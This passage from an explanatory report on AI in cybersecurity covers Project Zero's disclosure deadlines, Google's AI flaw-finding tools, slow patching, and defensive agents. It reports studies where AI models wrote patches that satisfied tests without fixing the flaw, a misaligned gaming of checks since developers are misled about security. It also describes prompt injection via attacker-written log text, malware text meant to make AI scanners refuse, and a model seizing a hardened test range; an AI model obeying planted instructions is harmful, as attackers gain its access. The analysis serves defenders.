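| Break-in to detection | 14 days (median, 2025) | Mandiant |
| Full fix of a critical flaw by an organisation | 43 days (median) | Verizon |
| Removal of a flaw from an application by its developers | 252 days (average, 2025 edition) | Veracode |

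Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is shortening its deadlines to try to get developers to fix flaws faster. On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the developer had fixed it. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Under the old policy, users also got up to 30 extra days to install a fix before the team published the details. Silvanovich argues that these extra days no longer serve their purpose, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately.

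Developers told Project Zero that a sudden change might lead them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others, or to stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. The gradual schedule is a response to these concerns. It is too early to know whether it will work.

### What Google did itself

Google's most direct response to the cases in its reports was to disable the accounts and other assets that attackers used. It also says it uses what it learns in its models' safeguards. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists making the company's products safer among its "proactive measures". Google has not published a measure of either step's effect. Losing an account must cause attackers some trouble, but probably not much when black-market sellers replace closed accounts for free. Google could help outsiders judge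 by publishing how often banned users return.

The clearest success Google describes is finding the zero-day exploit it reported in May, though it says only that the discovery may have prevented an attack.

Google also uses AI to find and fix flaws before attackers reach them. Its Big Sleep system searches for unknown flaws, and its CodeMender agent writes fixes. Agents scan every code change that Google deploys on its infrastructure, according to *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026). CodeMender became available to customers in July. It checks whether a suspected flaw is real by writing an attack and running it in an isolated environment that the customer controls, according to *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026). This should keep developers from wasting time on false alarms.

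The best evidence that AI has improved Google's search for flaws comes from Project Zero. Silvanovich writes that language models have increased the number of flaws the team reports, and that the team now finds several a week in software where it used to find a few a year. These figures don't show how many attacks were prevented. If attackers have similar tools, they may be finding many of the same flaws.

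Google has tried to give defenders a head start. Zorz (2026), in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, reports that trusted defenders received the Gemini 4 Argon model before developers, businesses and consumers, and without its cybersecurity guardrails. The head start helps only if defenders fix what they find before attackers get comparable models. It also makes defenders' accounts more attractive to thieves, since a stolen account could provide a strong model without those guardrails.

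### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Glasswing, an Anthropic project that uses AI to find flaws in important software, shows how slowly fixes can follow. Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI Metric*, cites a count by the security company VulnCheck of 26,153 findings, of which 2,096 had reached the people who maintain the software and 202 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck believes that human triage, or checking and sorting the findings, limits the speed of the whole process. The true number of fixes may be higher, because maintainers may not report back. Still, finding more flaws would do little for the software until people could deal with those already found.

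AI can write patches too, but the results so far are mixed at best. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and made no mistaken changes to the program's behaviour. Few patches passed. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

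Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to alter a program, add new flaws or hide old ones than to fix anything. They tested only six flaws, all difficult, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Still, the result is a good reason not to count AI-written patches as fixes until someone has checked them.

Ordinary tests may not catch a patch that leaves the flaw in place. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that AI tools can stop a program from crashing without fixing the underlying flaw, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference. Running a real attack, as CodeMender does, is a better test of whether a flaw exists, but it can't prove that a patch works, because an attacker may find a route the test didn't use.

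### Whether defenders need AI agents too

Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* argues that if attackers use agents for 90% of an attack, security teams must use them for 90% of their work on alerts, investigations and repairs. The company sells such defences, and attackers' reliance on agents doesn't mean defenders need them for the same share of their work. If an access key lacks permission to start machines, neither an agent nor a person can use it to start them, and that restriction requires no AI.

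Workload is a better argument for using agents in defense. Criminals who break in now often hand their access to others within seconds, so Mandiant advises security teams to treat even routine malware alerts as urgent. If a company gets 300 such alerts a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, checking them all takes 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. An agent could collect the relevant logs for each alert and pass on the few that look serious. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* goes further and proposes that agents handle everything from identifying an intrusion to containing it and repairing the damage.

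A fast response would have helped in the six-hour case, particularly if the attack happened at night, but a simple rule that suspends unexpected machines would also have worked at night. Palo Alto Networks replies that scripts and fixed plans may not work in situations they weren't written for. This is true, and it suggests using rules for the predictable parts of an attack and agents for the rest.

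Defensive agents also create new risks. An agent needs broad access to suspend servers and revoke logins, and an attacker who takes control of it gets that access too. The agent also has to read material that attackers can influence. A web server's log, for example, records text that visitors send, so an attacker could plant instructions there for the agent, a technique called prompt injection. TeamPCP has already put text in its malware, probably to make AI scanners refuse to examine it. An agent could also disconnect a hospital's servers by mistake, which could do more harm than the intrusion it was responding to.

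Governments have also warned about agents' access. In 2026, security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) urged organisations to set clear boundaries and guardrails for AI agents, according to ITPro. The guidance covers agents that organisations deploy themselves, including those used for security. Reacting to the September report, Ronald Lewis of the software security company Black Duck told ITPro that security teams now have to protect models, agents and prompts while defending against attackers who use AI. He thought the risks were growing faster than many organisations could measure or govern them.

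Defenders can limit the danger by letting agents take only steps that people can easily reverse, such as suspending a machine instead of deleting it. TechRadar suggests a similar division for patches, with close human review for high-risk changes and faster approval for the others. It is hard to know which changes are low-risk, since some of the faulty patches that Mierczuk and colleagues studied altered programs only subtly. A commentator quoted in Security Boulevard's *Google’s Defense Platform Leans on AI to Protect Against Fountier AI Threats* (2026) says that trust should depend on a record of which model wrote each fix and how the fix was checked. He thinks such records are at an early stage, which limits how much freedom teams can responsibly give the tools.

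Basic measures may not be enough against the best agents. GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardened Zero Energy range in every run. But nobody was responding to alerts, so the result strengthens the case for a fast response, whether by people, rules or agents. For an organisation that can't afford everything, restricting credentials still seems the best place to start. It would have limited most of the attacks described so far, and a defensive agent is much safer if its credentials give it only limited access.
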